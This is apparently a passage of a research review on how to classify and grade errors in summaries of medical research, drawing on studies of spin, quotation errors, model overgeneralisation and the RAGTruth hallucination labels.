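In one example, the input has "No pleural effusion or pneumothorax" and the output has "Small pleural effusion". The physician labeled this a "fabricated claim" and gave it the highest risk grade. RadMatch would match the two statements about effusion and record a reversed finding. The error is a misreading under the definitions used here for summaries, because the source mentions pleural effusion and rules it out.

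## Spin and misquotation in papers written by people

People distorted research findings long before language models did, and medical researchers have been counting the distortions since the 1980s. Some count spin, which is reporting that makes a study's results look better than they are. Others count quotation errors, in which an author cites a paper for a claim it doesn't support. Both groups compare a text with its source, as evaluators of AI summaries do, and have had to decide which errors are serious.

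### Spin in reports of trials

A trial's primary outcome is the main result that the investigators set out to measure. If chance could easily explain the difference between the groups on that outcome, the result is not statistically significant and the trial has failed to show a benefit.

Boutron, Dutton and colleagues (2010), in *Reporting and interpretation of randomized controlled trials with statistically nonsignificant results*, examined 72 published trials of this kind. They defined spin as a way of reporting that highlights a benefit despite such a result, or distracts readers from it, whatever the motive. It took three main forms:

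- Authors dwell on other results that were significant, such as a secondary outcome, a subgroup of patients or improvement within the treated group.
- Authors present the lack of a significant difference as proof that two treatments work equally well.
- Authors claim a benefit regardless.

Spin appeared in 18% of the titles, 58% of the abstract conclusions and 50% of the main-text conclusions. *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that later audits found it in 47 to 71% of the abstracts of such trials, depending on the field.

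The rate was higher still in *Abstracts of randomized controlled trials in pediatric dentistry* (2023), at 40 of 51 abstracts. The most common tactic in the results sections, with 11 cases, was comparing patients with their own condition before treatment, which ignores the control group. Ten abstracts focused on a single significant primary outcome or time point, and eight on secondary outcomes.

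Every number in a spun abstract can be correct, so an annotator who checks only the figures may miss the spin. *Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reprints an abstract from a breast cancer trial that compared treatment A with treatment B. The rate of disease progression was 8% lower on A, but the confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) ran from 26% lower to 14% higher. The investigators still concluded that A was "at least as effective" as B.

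Other researchers rewrote this abstract to remove the spin and concluded that A "was not more effective". Read strictly, this overstates the evidence against A, because the interval also allows for a worthwhile benefit. The drug X summary has a similar error in its claim of "no effect" on hospital admissions.

### Which kinds of spin are worst

Yavchitz, Ravaud and colleagues (2016), in *A new classification of spin in systematic reviews and meta-analyses*, extended the idea to papers that pool the results of many studies. They identified 39 types of spin, 21 of which can occur in an abstract, and sorted them into three categories:

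- **Misleading reporting** leaves out or distorts information about methods or results. One abstract gave the number of trials in the review as 36 without mentioning that only 8 contributed to the main analysis.
- **Misleading interpretation** draws a conclusion that the results don't support. The authors of one review called albumin, a protein given to seriously ill patients, "a safe treatment". Their estimate of the risk of death was 11% higher with albumin, with an interval from 5% lower to 28% higher.
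- **Inappropriate extrapolation** carries the results too far. One review covered a whole class of psoriasis drugs, but its authors drew a conclusion about a single drug.

Yavchitz and colleagues asked 122 members of Cochrane, an organisation that produces systematic reviews, to rank the 21 types of spin that occur in abstracts by severity, meaning how likely each was to distort a reader's interpretation. Each participant sorted the types into three piles, then placed them in seven bins from −3 (less severe) to +3 (more severe). The table shows some of the results, along with the most similar type of error in a summary.

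| Rank | Type of spin | Mean rating | Nearest type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recommending a treatment without support from the findings | 1.83 | Overstated finding |
| 2 | Suggesting an unsupported benefit in the title | 1.43 | Overstated finding |
| 3 | Selecting or overemphasising favourable results on efficacy | 0.75 | Omission |
| 4 | Claiming safety from a nonsignificant result with a wide interval | 0.46 | Misreading |
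| 12 | Claiming equivalence from a nonsignificant result with a wide interval | −0.19 | Misreading |
| 15 | Extending the findings to another population or setting | −0.43 | Dropped qualifier |

Ranks 4 and 12 involve the same statistical mistake, but participants considered it worse when it hid a possible harm. So severity depends on what a claim is about as well as the type of error. By this ranking, the advice to prescribe drug X would be worse than the sentence that dropped the age limit.

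The ratings are relative: they average almost exactly zero across the 21 types, so a negative rating means that a type was judged less severe than the others, not that it is harmless. Participants disagreed considerably, with standard deviations between 1.2 and 1.8 points. The top two types are clearly ahead of the rest, but ranks 4 to 8 are only 0.3 points apart and could easily change order in another survey.

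Yavchitz and colleagues also point out that the participants judged types of spin without a real review in front of them. Concealing a drug's effects on the heart seems worse than concealing nausea, though both are the same type of spin. The survey didn't measure whether the top-ranked types mislead readers most.

*Spin and reporting quality in systematic reviews of nonrandomized studies* (2026) nevertheless uses the ranking to grade abstracts, rating severity as "high" if an abstract contains any of the nine worst types. This rule ignores how large the distortion is and what consequences it has. The paper also counts an interval as wide only if its ends are more than 1.0 apart on a ratio scale. The albumin interval, from 0.95 to 1.28, would not qualify, although Yavchitz and colleagues used it to illustrate the problem. A fixed threshold makes annotators more consistent, but it can exclude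 cases that the definition was meant to catch.

### Quotation errors

When medical authors cite a paper, they usually make a short claim about it. Researchers in this field call that claim a quotation, even if it isn't word for word. A quotation error is a mistake in the claim, as opposed to a misspelled name or a wrong page number.

Most studies divide these errors into major and minor. *Accuracy of cited "facts" in medical research articles* (Mogull, 2017) defines an error as major if the source fails to support the claim, is unrelated to it or contradicts it. Minor errors are oversimplifications, generalisations and trivial inaccuracies, such as writing "42 patients" when the source had 42 abscesses in 40 patients.

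These grades mix error type with severity. In one of Mogull's examples, a paper reported no association between retinol (vitamin A) in the blood and cancer, but the study it cited covered only breast cancer. The error counts as minor because it is a generalisation, yet a reader could wrongly conclude that researchers had ruled out a link with every cancer. The severity of a dropped qualifier should depend on which words are missing.

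The "major" category in these studies also combines fabricated claims with misreadings. In a 1985 study, De Lacey and colleagues found a claim about memory in Korsakoff's syndrome, a brain disorder, but the cited sources never mentioned the syndrome. In a summary, that would be a fabricated claim, whereas a quotation that contradicts its source would be a misreading.

#### How common they are

*Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) pooled 28 studies and estimated that a quarter of references had an error. An update, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025), included 46 studies and about 32,000 quotations. The table compares both with Mogull's estimate.

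| | Studies | All errors | Major | Minor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jergas and Baethge, 2015 | 28 | 25.4% | 11.9% | 11.5% |
| Mogull, 2017 | 15 | 14.5% | about 9.4% | about 5.1% |
| Baethge and Jergas, 2025 | 46 | 16.9% | 8.0% | 7.8% |

The fall from 25.4% to 16.9% reflects a change in how errors were counted, not better scholarship. Authors often cite the same paper more than once, and many studies divided the number of errors by the number of references rather than the number of quotations. Suppose an article cites 100 papers a total of 160 times and gets 24 of the quotations wrong. The error rate is 24% per reference but 15% per quotation. Baethge and Jergas recalculated the 2015 result per quotation and got 17.0%. They found no trend in error rates since the 1980s.

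The error rate also depends on what counts as an error. Some studies count citing a review for a finding from an earlier paper as a minor error, even if the finding is correct. Removing these indirect citations from the 2015 analysis lowers the total error rate from 25.4% to 21.5%. Mogull excluded them where the data allowed, which helps to explain why major errors make up 65% of his total but only about half in the other two analyses.

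Individual studies in the 2015 analysis reported total error rates from 6.7% to 83%. The pooled rates are therefore averages of studies with very different samples and methods, and a new study could plausibly find anything from 5% to 46%. Even so, more than three quarters of the studies in the update found rates above 10%.

Summarizing one paper is a different task from citing many, so a rate of one error in six quotations is not a benchmark for language models. It does show that text written by experts and reviewed by other experts can contain many unsupported claims.

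### Agreement on errors and on their importance

Seven of the 46 studies in the update reported agreement between coders, with an average kappa of 0.73. This is much higher than the 0.44 among annotators of news summaries or the 0.11 among radiologists who graded discrepancies. The task is narrower, since a coder only has to decide whether one source supports one claim. The average may also overstate agreement, because most studies didn't report it.

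The good agreement may not extend to small errors. Only one study in the 2015 analysis, from surgical journals, reported kappa separately for major and minor errors, and its kappa for minor errors was 0.26.

Comparing research plans with finished papers shows more clearly where coders disagree. Many researchers register a study before it begins by publishing a dated plan of what they will measure and how, but the final paper often differs from the plan. A meta-analysis of more than 6,000 publications estimated that 29 to 37% of registered studies have at least one discrepancy in a primary outcome.

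The TARG Meta-Research Group (2022), in *Discrepancy review*, tested whether specialised reviewers could catch such differences before publication by comparing 21 manuscripts submitted to two journals with their registrations. At first, the reviewers checked 18 features of each study, such as hypotheses, sample size and outcomes, and rated any problem as negligible, minor or major. Agreement was low. When neither the registration nor the manuscript mentioned a feature, some reviewers rated the gap negligible and others minor. They also differed in how often they chose "not applicable".

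The group then switched to eight guiding questions and a smaller set of judgements. Agreement was far better on factual questions than on importance.

| Question about the submitted manuscripts | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Is there a problem with the registration itself, such as not being permanent? | 1.00 |
| Is this a secondary paper from a registered trial? | 0.67 |
| How important is it to address the discrepancies? | 0.05 |

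The coders rated importance as "quite", "somewhat" or "not important". They agreed on 5 manuscripts, were one step apart on 7 and two steps apart on 1. Kappa for the published versions was −0.21, although the coders gave the same rating to 4 out of 7. These values are all imprecise because there were so few manuscripts.

The coders easily settled their differences on importance by talking, often because one had noticed evidence that the other had missed. But the coder who had given the more serious rating usually persuaded the other, so agreement after discussion may partly reflect who argued for the higher grade. Evaluators of summaries should record independent ratings before any discussion.

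### Where the categories fit summaries

Spin research describes dropped qualifiers and overstated findings well, while the error lists for translation and radiology mostly cover them poorly. Extrapolating a result to another population drops a qualifier, and making an unsupported recommendation overstates a finding. Researchers have since directly measured overgeneralisation by language models, which falls under the same headings.

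The classification has no category for invention, because Yavchitz and colleagues assumed that the results exist and asked how favourably a paper presents them. The claim of fewer strokes in the drug X summary would be hard to place, and the invented trial dates would not count as spin, since they don't make anything look better. Yavchitz and colleagues also left out distortions that make a treatment look worse, such as exaggerating a side effect, which a summary can contain too.

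Quotation studies count claims that the cited source doesn't support at all, but only if the source exists. Jergas and Baethge excluded references that nobody could trace, so their error rate would not have included a model's citations of non-existent papers.

### Errors inherited from the source

A model can also reproduce spin faithfully. Yun and colleagues asked 22 language models to rate the treatment's benefit from 0 to 10, based on 30 abstracts of cancer trials and 30 versions rewritten without spin. The models' ratings were on average 3.38 points higher for the abstracts with spin, compared with 0.71 points for human experts in an earlier experiment. Many of the models could recognise spin when asked directly, yet it still affected their ratings.

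The models also wrote plain-language summaries of all 60 abstracts. Three of the models then rated the benefit from the summaries alone, and their ratings were 2.5, 3.6 and 4.3 points higher when the original abstract was spun. The summaries had evidently kept the spin, though Yun and colleagues could not tell whether the models had amplified it. No people rated the summaries. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the effects may differ in size now.

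When a model was asked to decide whether an abstract contained spin before rating the benefit, the gap fell from 3.38 to 1.14 points. Giving the model the correct answer reduced the gap only to 1.94. Asking the model to decide helped less on a second set of 150 abstracts from other specialties. Yun and colleagues tested this method only on ratings, so they did not show that it would improve a summary.

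Whether an inherited distortion counts as an error depends on whether the summary is judged against the abstract or the trial's overall result. One trial in the cancer set tested whether adding "intervention A" to an examination of the cervix would detect more precancerous changes. The detection rates were 21.8% with it and 19.9% without it, not a significant difference. In the original abstract, the investigators emphasised women with mildly abnormal test results, for whom the rates were 14.4% and 11.4%, and concluded that the intervention gave a meaningful increase. A summary that repeats this conclusion is faithful to the abstract but omits the most important finding, that the overall difference was not significant.

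Many test sets for scientific summarisation use papers' own abstracts as reference summaries. *Less is More* (2026) reviews evidence against this practice, including abstracts that give different numbers from the full text, report harms incompletely or draw conclusions stronger than the evidence supports. A model that corrected an abstract's spin could lose points on such a test set.

Claims also tend to be stated more confidently in abstracts than in the papers themselves. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) used a language model to rate how strongly authors stated their main result in different sections of about 14,000 articles. The claim was weakest in the discussion section in six of the eight journals, with the humanities and social science journals as the exceptions. All the ratings came from one model, GPT-OSS 120B,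 and all the journals came from one publisher. The ratings also don't show which section had the right level of confidence.

In some journals the strongest claims were in the conclusions rather than the abstract, so an evaluator who uses the full paper as the standard may still find that its conclusions conflict with its results. For example, a summary of the albumin review that calls albumin safe agrees with the authors' conclusion but not with their figures. The evaluator needs a rule for such conflicts, and for most purposes the reported results should take precedence over the authors' interpretation of them.

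Checking summaries against the underlying data would be an even stricter standard, because a paper can misreport its own results or switch outcomes after registration. But that means auditing the research, which few evaluators of summaries can do. A paper can also misstate earlier work, as the quotation studies show, and a summary that accurately repeats the error will pass a check against that paper alone.

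As a practical compromise, evaluators can check each claim against the full paper and note separately whether the abstract contains the same distortion. If the model was given only the abstract, an overstatement copied from it is weak evidence that the model summarises badly. That overstatement still misleads the reader, so it should count when evaluators judge whether the summary is safe to use.

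## Overstated findings in model summaries: the 4,900-summary study

Spin comes from a paper's authors, but a language model can also overstate a finding that they stated carefully. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) measured how often this happens by comparing 4,900 model-written summaries with their source texts. The study tested ten models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 2 to ChatGPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. All ten date from early 2025 or before, so the error rates describe older models.

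The study's 4,900 summaries included 4,300 of abstracts and 600 of full-length articles. There were 200 abstracts, half from four leading medical journals and half from general science journals such as *Nature* and *Science*. The 100 full-length articles reported clinical studies, and for each one Peters and Chin-Yee also had an expert's summary from *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors.

### Three shifts in scope

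The study looked for three ways a summary can make a claim broader than its source. The examples come from the study and are shortened here.

| Shift | Abstract | Model's summary |
|---|---|---|
| From a specific group to a generic claim | Among patients who had a hip or knee replaced, aspirin led to more blood clots within 90 days than enoxaparin. | Enoxaparin is more effective than aspirin at preventing clots after these operations. |
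| From past to present tense | Drinking coffee did not lead to significantly more premature heartbeats. | Coffee does not significantly increase premature heartbeats. |
| From description to recommendation | The results support using the Mediterranean diet in patients with heart disease. | The diet should be considered as a preferred approach for these patients. |

A generic is a present-tense claim about a whole category, with no quantifier such as "some" or "75%" in its subject. A reader of the generic "Statins reduce cardiovascular events" cannot tell whether this holds for some, most or all patients.

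Under the definitions used here, a summary usually drops a qualifier when it turns a specific claim into a generic one, and it overstates the finding when it adds a recommendation. The two often occur together. One abstract reported that either of two weekly doses of dulaglutide improved blood sugar more than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients and left out the doses, the placebo and the 26 weeks.

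Peters and Chin-Yee had two experts in text analysis and science communication label texts "generalised" if their claims about results included at least one generic, present-tense claim or recommendation, and "restricted" if they included none. A third researcher, who did not know which texts came from models, coded 100 texts independently. Agreement between coders (kappa) ranged from 0.79 to 0.95, far above the 0.44 among the annotators of news summaries.

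The task probably explains much of the difference. The coders looked for grammatical features, such as present-tense verbs, and did not have to decide whether a change would mislead anyone. Peters and Chin-Yee describe only the third coder as blinded, so knowing where a text came from may have influenced the other two in borderline cases.

### Net counts and individual counts

The study counts overgeneralisation in two ways. The individual count is the number of restricted texts whose summaries were generalised. The net count is the number of generalised summaries minus the number of generalised sources, so summaries that narrow a claim cancel out those that widen one:

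net count = texts widened − texts narrowed

Claude 2 widened the claims of 10 of the 200 abstracts and narrowed those of 13. Because these changes mostly cancel out, the number of generalised texts fell only from 108 abstracts to 105 summaries, a net count of −3, which the study reports as 0. A net count can show whether a model tends to broaden claims, but a reader who wants to know how often a summary departs from its source needs both individual counts.

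For the newer models, the two counts are close because these models seldom narrowed a finding. ChatGPT-4o, for example, widened the findings of 48 of the 100 medical abstracts and narrowed those of 3, for a net count of 45. The table gives the net counts for these 100 abstracts under three prompts. The simple prompt asked only for a summary, the systematic prompt told the model to take a deep breath and work step by step, and the accuracy prompt told it not to introduce inaccuracies.

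| Model | Simple prompt | Systematic prompt | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 14 | 17 | 26 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 30 | 30 | 36 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 45 | 55 | 60 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 21 | not tested | not tested |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 31 | not tested | not tested |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 69 | 56 | 73 |
| Claude 2 | −1 | not tested | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11 | 19 | 4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 20 | not tested | not tested |
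| DeepSeek | 26 | 48 | 67 |

The study's best-known result is that three newer models, ChatGPT-4o, LLaMA 3.3 and DeepSeek, overgeneralised in 26 to 73% of cases. That range is based on net counts and understates how often the models widened a claim when they could, because 20 of the 100 abstracts were already generalised and could not be widened further. With the accuracy prompt, LLaMA 3.3 widened 73 of the remaining 80.

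The rates do not apply to science in general. Of the 100 abstracts from general science journals, 88 were already generalised, which left only 12 to widen. With the simple prompt, GPT-3.5 Turbo's net count for these abstracts was 0, GPT-4 Turbo's was 3, and LLaMA 2's and Claude 2's were negative. Nearly all of the measured widening was therefore in abstracts from four medical journals whose authors write cautiously.

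Peters and Chin-Yee conclude that newer models tended to do worse. The table supports this within the LLaMA and Claude families, but the figures for the GPT models rose from 14 to 45 and then fell to 21. With the simple prompt, DeepSeek and ChatGPT-4.5 also did better than the older GPT-4 Turbo and LLaMA 2.

The Claude models did best overall, and their summaries did not differ significantly from the abstracts. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a net count of 20 (p = 0.064), almost the same as the 21 for ChatGPT-4.5 (p = 0.047), which the study lists among the models that overgeneralised significantly. Neither p-value meets the study's corrected threshold of 0.025. The evidence that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was more faithful than ChatGPT-4.5 is therefore very weak.

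### Asking for accuracy

The accuracy prompt roughly doubled the odds of a generalised summary compared with the simple prompt (odds ratio 1.90, confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). The effect varied between models. DeepSeek's net count rose by 41 and LLaMA 3.3's by 4, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell by 7.

Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that an instruction to avoid inaccuracies might cause them, much as people told not to think of a pink elephant tend to think of one. They did not test this. A simpler possible explanation is that the prompt produced longer summaries. A single present-tense claim is enough for a text to count as generalised, so a longer summary has more chances to include one. The statistical analysis did not adjust for length.

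### Compared with expert summaries

For the full-length articles, the odds that a model's summary was generalised were 4.85 times those for an expert's summary of the same article. The expert summaries did not differ significantly from the articles.

Peters and Chin-Yee describe this result as "nearly five times more likely", but 4.85 is a ratio of odds, not probabilities. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. If 40% of expert summaries were generalised, their odds would be 0.4 / 0.6 = 0.67. Multiplying by 4.85 gives odds of 3.23 for the models' summaries, which means 76% of them would be generalised, just under twice the experts' rate.

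The 4.85 also combines models with very different odds ratios, about 2 for GPT-4 Turbo, 17 for ChatGPT-4o and 29 for DeepSeek. The experts were specialists writing for other doctors. Peters and Chin-Yee note that press officers, who have more reason to exaggerate, might have done less well against the models.

### How much depends on the verb

The study's headline counts depend almost entirely on tense. A generic is in the present tense by definition, and a recommendation nearly always is, so a text with no present-tense claim about its results is almost certain to be classed as restricted, even if it has other errors. The study breaks its results down by type of shift only for the four older models. For each of these models and every prompt, the number of texts that became generalised exactly matches the number that went from past to present tense.

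Tense is an imperfect sign of scope. A summary of the drug X trial could say that drug X lowers HbA1c over 26 weeks in patients over 65 with type 2 diabetes. That sentence keeps every limit, but the summary would be counted as generalised because "lowers" is in the present tense. The sentence "Patients on drug X had fewer strokes" would not be counted as generalised, because it is in the past tense, even though the trial never measured strokes.

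In one similar example from the study, an abstract reported that bariatric surgery "was associated" with fewer obesity-related cancers than no surgery among adults with obesity. DeepSeek's summary kept the population, the comparison and the cautious word "associated", but changed "was" to "is", which counts as a shift to a generic. In another example, ChatGPT-4o turned an association between healthy habits and a lower risk of diabetes into the claim that each habit "significantly lowers" the risk. The study lists this as a change of tense, but the change from an association to a cause is more serious.

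The measure also has no severity weights like MQM's, so a changed verb counts as much as an unsupported recommendation. Members of Cochrane ranked such recommendations as the worst type of spin in abstracts, but the older models rarely added them. With the simple prompt, the four models together added recommendations to 19 summaries and removed them from 30, so their summaries were slightly more cautious than the originals about the shift most likely to change what a doctor does.

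### Is a change of scope always an error?

In *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Grawitch objects that the study treats normal summarising as a mistake. Abstracts are among the most compressed and cautious parts of a paper, so almost any rewording that makes a result easier to use will count as a deviation. Authors also go well beyond the abstract when they interpret their results in discussion sections. Grawitch accepts that the study detects departures from the abstract's wording, but not that it can separate exaggeration from reasonable inference.

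Peters and Chin-Yee anticipated much of this in their paper. They agree that broad claims can be justified and useful, and they did not assess whether the evidence supported any particular one. They argue that someone who asks only for a summary has not asked for the model's own inferences, and that the original researchers may have avoided a broader claim because they lacked the evidence for it. Peters also told Live Science (*AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details*) that generalisation can seem harmless or helpful until a reader realises it has changed the meaning of the research.

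Grawitch's description of abstracts fits the medical journals in the study, where only 20 of 100 were generalised, but not the science journals. It also doesn't fit most of the journals Thelwall examined, where a language model judged that the abstract stated the main result more strongly than the discussion did. Thelwall chose not to compare the model's ratings with human ones because he wanted to know how models read the text. He worries that a model without access to a paywalled article will learn its findings from the abstract alone and repeat them too confidently. Peters and Chin-Yee's measure would miss overstatements carried over from the abstract in this way.

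How much a summary can safely leave out about a finding's scope depends on who uses it. Spitale and Germani (2026), in *The 42 problem in AI-assisted research*, argue that someone choosing which papers to read closely may need only the direction of a result, while someone writing a clinical guideline needs the conditions under which it holds. They consider those conditions part of a research finding, so omitting them changes the claim. They also warn that a summary may be reused for another purpose. For example, a researcher might save a summary written for screening papers and later use it in a grant application, with no sign of what it left out. This is a prediction, since nobody has yet followed a model's summary from its first use to its last.

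The objection is therefore stronger against rating the severity of a shift than against recording it. An annotator can record that a summary dropped "over 26 weeks" without deciding whether the reader needed to know that, but the severity of the error depends on whether the reader did. A change of tense that leaves every limit on the finding in place may not need marking.

### How people and models read generic claims

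A later study, *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026), tested whether these differences in wording affect readers. In it, 192 laypeople and 240 people with postgraduate degrees read one-sentence findings from psychology and medicine. Each finding appeared as a generic, in the past tense or with a hedge such as "might" or "the study suggests". Participants rated how widely it applied on a five-point scale, from only the people studied to all people. ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 answered the same questions 50 times each.

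Across all groups, ratings were 0.36 points lower for past-tense claims and 0.30 points lower for hedged claims than for generics. Wording affects how broadly readers take a finding, but only by about a third of a point. The table compares four groups with laypeople.

| Group | Rating of generics, compared with laypeople | Effect of switching to the past tense, compared with laypeople |
|---|---|---|
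| Psychologists | −0.32 | −0.49 |
| Biomedical researchers | −0.48 | −0.24 |
| ChatGPT-5 | +0.25 | +0.20 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.53 | +0.28 |

Psychologists and biomedical researchers read generics more narrowly than laypeople did. A scientist may therefore write a generic and assume that readers will infer its limits, when many will not. The past tense made the researchers even more cautious, but laypeople still applied past-tense findings broadly, so a change of tense can matter more to an expert than to a lay reader.

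The results cast doubt on one of the remedies Peters and Chin-Yee suggested in 2025, which was for developers to make their systems summarise findings in the past tense. This would lower a model's score on their measure, but Peters and colleagues now say it may not reliably stop laypeople from overgeneralising.

They also asked which wording would best report a statistically significant, medium-sized effect. Among the people who chose one, 64% preferred "this study suggests", 16% the past tense and 6% a generic. ChatGPT-5 chose the generic in 26 of its 50 answers, often on the grounds that it was clearer for non-experts. This preference might help explain why models write so many generics, although choosing a wording in a survey is a different task from summarising a paper.

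The participants saw single sentences without the rest of the paper. The ratings also don't separate how broad a sentence sounds from how broadly the reader believes the finding applies. Someone who gives "statins reduce cardiovascular events" a high rating may only mean that the sentence sounds broad.

### Newer models

There seems to be no direct replication with 2026 models. Grawitch tried the three prompts on Peters and Chin-Yee's own article with ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the shifts did not reliably appear. He notes that a test on one article is only an anecdote.

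The closest larger study measures certainty instead of scope. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had models rewrite scientific and medical texts, then had GPT-5.4-mini judge whether the original or the rewrite sounded more certain. When five models worked on whole abstracts, 15 to 25% of the claims changed in certainty, and increases were 3 to 11 times as common as decreases. Belem and colleagues validated the judge against people only for single sentences, so they treat the results for whole abstracts as initial evidence.

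Some of the advice from 2025 does not carry over to these models:

- **Choice of model.** Peters and Chin-Yee recommended Claude for summarising science. In the newer study, Claude Haiku 4.5 made 21% of the claims in abstracts more certain, compared with 11% for GPT-5.4-nano. Among larger models that rewrote single findings as news, the figures were 32% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 15% for GPT-5.4.
- **Temperature.** This setting controls how random a model's output is. In 2025, lowering it from 0.7 to 0 cut the odds of a generalised summary by 76%. Belem and colleagues found more distortion at 0 than at their usual setting of 1, and most of the extra changes made claims more certain.
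- **Prompts.** Asking for accuracy backfired in 2025. In the newer study, three added instructions (to preserve meaning, avoid unsupported content and preserve certainty) reduced the share of distorted news sentences from 64% to 42%.

These contrasts show that none of the three pieces of advice is a safe general rule. They do not prove that the models have changed, because the two studies measure different things.

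People also agree much less on whether one sentence sounds surer than another than on whether a verb is in the present tense, though certainty is closer to what matters to a reader. When Belem and colleagues had 129 people compare pairs of texts, agreement was low (Krippendorff's alpha was about 0.25). The judging model agreed with the group's average better than a typical participant did (a Kendall's tau of 0.47 against 0.34), so it is a reasonable substitute for one annotator, but the low alpha means many individual verdicts are open to dispute.

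The strongest models of late 2026 still overstate what papers establish, at least in a task related to summarization. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) asked models from OpenAI and Anthropic whether anyone had already studied each of 40 research questions. The questions came from newly accepted papers, so they were still open in the literature the models could search. The models claimed 43 times that a cited paper answered the question or came close, and 34 of these claims were wrong. When Zyskind had the models check the cited papers separately, the models rejected 31 of the 34 wrong claims. A separate check may therefore catch many overstatements a model makes while writing.

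Some recent models also make the opposite error. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) had 12 models revise paragraphs from papers to withstand peer review. In paragraphs that analysed results, GPT-6 Astra wrote 1.30 qualifications per 100 words that the original paragraph did not support, compared with 0.04 in the original authors' own versions. It also retracted 8% of the original authors' claims across all the paragraphs. Two PhD students checked its changes against the full papers and found that the retractions mostly corrected real overstatements, but most of the added qualifications were redundant.

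When asked only for a scientifically accurate paragraph, with no mention of review, GPT-6 Astra produced about 80% as many of these qualifications. In 2025, by contrast, asking for accuracy had made most models' claims broader. The models here were revising paragraphs and may behave differently when summarising papers. But evaluators who look only for overstated claims would miss a summary that made a well-supported finding sound doubtful.

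## Subtle and evident errors: RAGTruth and FaithBench

Peters and Chin-Yee did not grade how severe the overgeneralisations were, but two datasets from 2024, RAGTruth and FaithBench, have labels for different degrees of unfaithfulness. Both consist of text that models wrote about news and everyday topics. Newer models have since replaced the ones that wrote it, so the error rates are out of date, but researchers still use the labels.

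### RAGTruth's four labels

*RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) contains 17,790 responses from six models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2. (RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds documents and a model bases its answer on them.) The models answered each question from three short passages, described restaurants and bars from database records and reviews, or summarised news stories. Annotators with degrees in English, communications or similar subjects marked each error span and gave it one of four labels.

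| Label | Source | Model's text |
|---|---|---|
| Evident conflict | Most of 500 injured people went to Kathmandu by road. | A team airlifted them. |
| Subtle conflict | The law bars "disparaging" trademarks. | The law bars "disqualified" trademarks. |
| Evident baseless information | A couple divorced in 1968. | They later reconciled. |
| Subtle baseless information | Stir in onions. | Stir in cooked onions. |

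An evident conflict contradicts the source in a way that is easy to verify, such as a wrong number or a misspelled name. A subtle conflict changes the intended meaning, often by replacing a term with one that has different implications. Evident baseless information is invented detail, and subtle baseless information is an inference, opinion or common assumption that the source doesn't state.

In a summary of research, most conflicts would be misreadings, and evident baseless information would be a fabricated claim. Dropped qualifiers don't clearly belong to one category. If a summary of the drug X trial leaves out the age limit, one annotator could call this a subtle conflict because the meaning has changed, and another could call it subtle baseless information because the claim now goes beyond the source.

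Models often treated empty fields in the database records as "no". This error accounted for 209 of the 354 errors in GPT-4's descriptions of businesses. Niu and colleagues classified these errors as evident baseless information and gave them an extra tag. A summary would contain the same error if it reported that a drug had no side effects when the paper never mentioned side effects.

### High agreement, many missed errors

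Two annotators labelled each response independently, and a third review followed if they differed considerably. They agreed on 91.8% of responses and 78.8% of spans, without correction for chance. Annotators found errors in 43.1% of responses. If both flagged errors at that rate, chance agreement on responses would be 0.431² + 0.569² = 0.51, and kappa would be roughly (0.918 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51) = 0.83, which is high.

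Niu and colleagues don't explain when two spans count as the same, so the span figure is harder to correct. They also give no agreement figure for the four labels, so their data don't show whether two people would agree on which errors are evident and which are subtle.

The annotators also missed many errors. *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a re-annotation of 408 responses that raised the number of error spans from 86 to 865. Yu, Zhang and colleagues then re-annotated 2,675 responses themselves and reported 1.68 times more cases of hallucination than in the original labels. If the missed errors include many dropped qualifiers and overstated findings, the original labels are a poor guide to how often models make those two kinds of error.

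Some of the increase may come from a stricter standard. Yu, Zhang and colleagues were also testing their own error detector, and each new error span could turn one of its false alarms into a correct detection.

Another benchmark, from *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026), measured how often annotators are right. After two rounds of training, individual annotators were right about 77% of the time. When two agreed, they were right 89% of the time.

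### Hard to spot or serious?

The labels "evident" and "subtle" seem to describe how easy an error is to spot, but Niu and colleagues also call the evident types "more severe", which is a different property. A summary's error about the drug X trial, whose patients were over 65, could be easy or hard to spot and, in either case, severe or minor.

| | Little effect on the reader | Could affect treatment |
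|---|---|---|
| Easy to spot | The trial ran from 2019 to 2021. | Patients on drug X had fewer strokes. |
| Hard to spot | The patients were 65 or older. | Drug X has no effect on hospital admissions. |

A serious error may do more harm when it is subtle than when it is obvious, because readers are less likely to catch it. An evaluator who treats "subtle" as "minor" would grade the claim about admissions as leniently as the one about age.

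The labels also don't reliably show how easy an error is to notice. One source passage recommends 3D pregnancy scans between 20 and 32 weeks, with the best pictures between 24 and 30. A model wrote that the best pictures come between 20 and 32 weeks. Annotators labeled this an evident conflict, although both numbers are in the passage and a reader has to compare the sentences closely to notice the error. In another case, a reviewer praised a bar's happy hour, and a model wrote that it ran "daily from 4 pm to 7 pm". The dataset's guide gives this as an example of subtle baseless information, but the hours are plainly invented.

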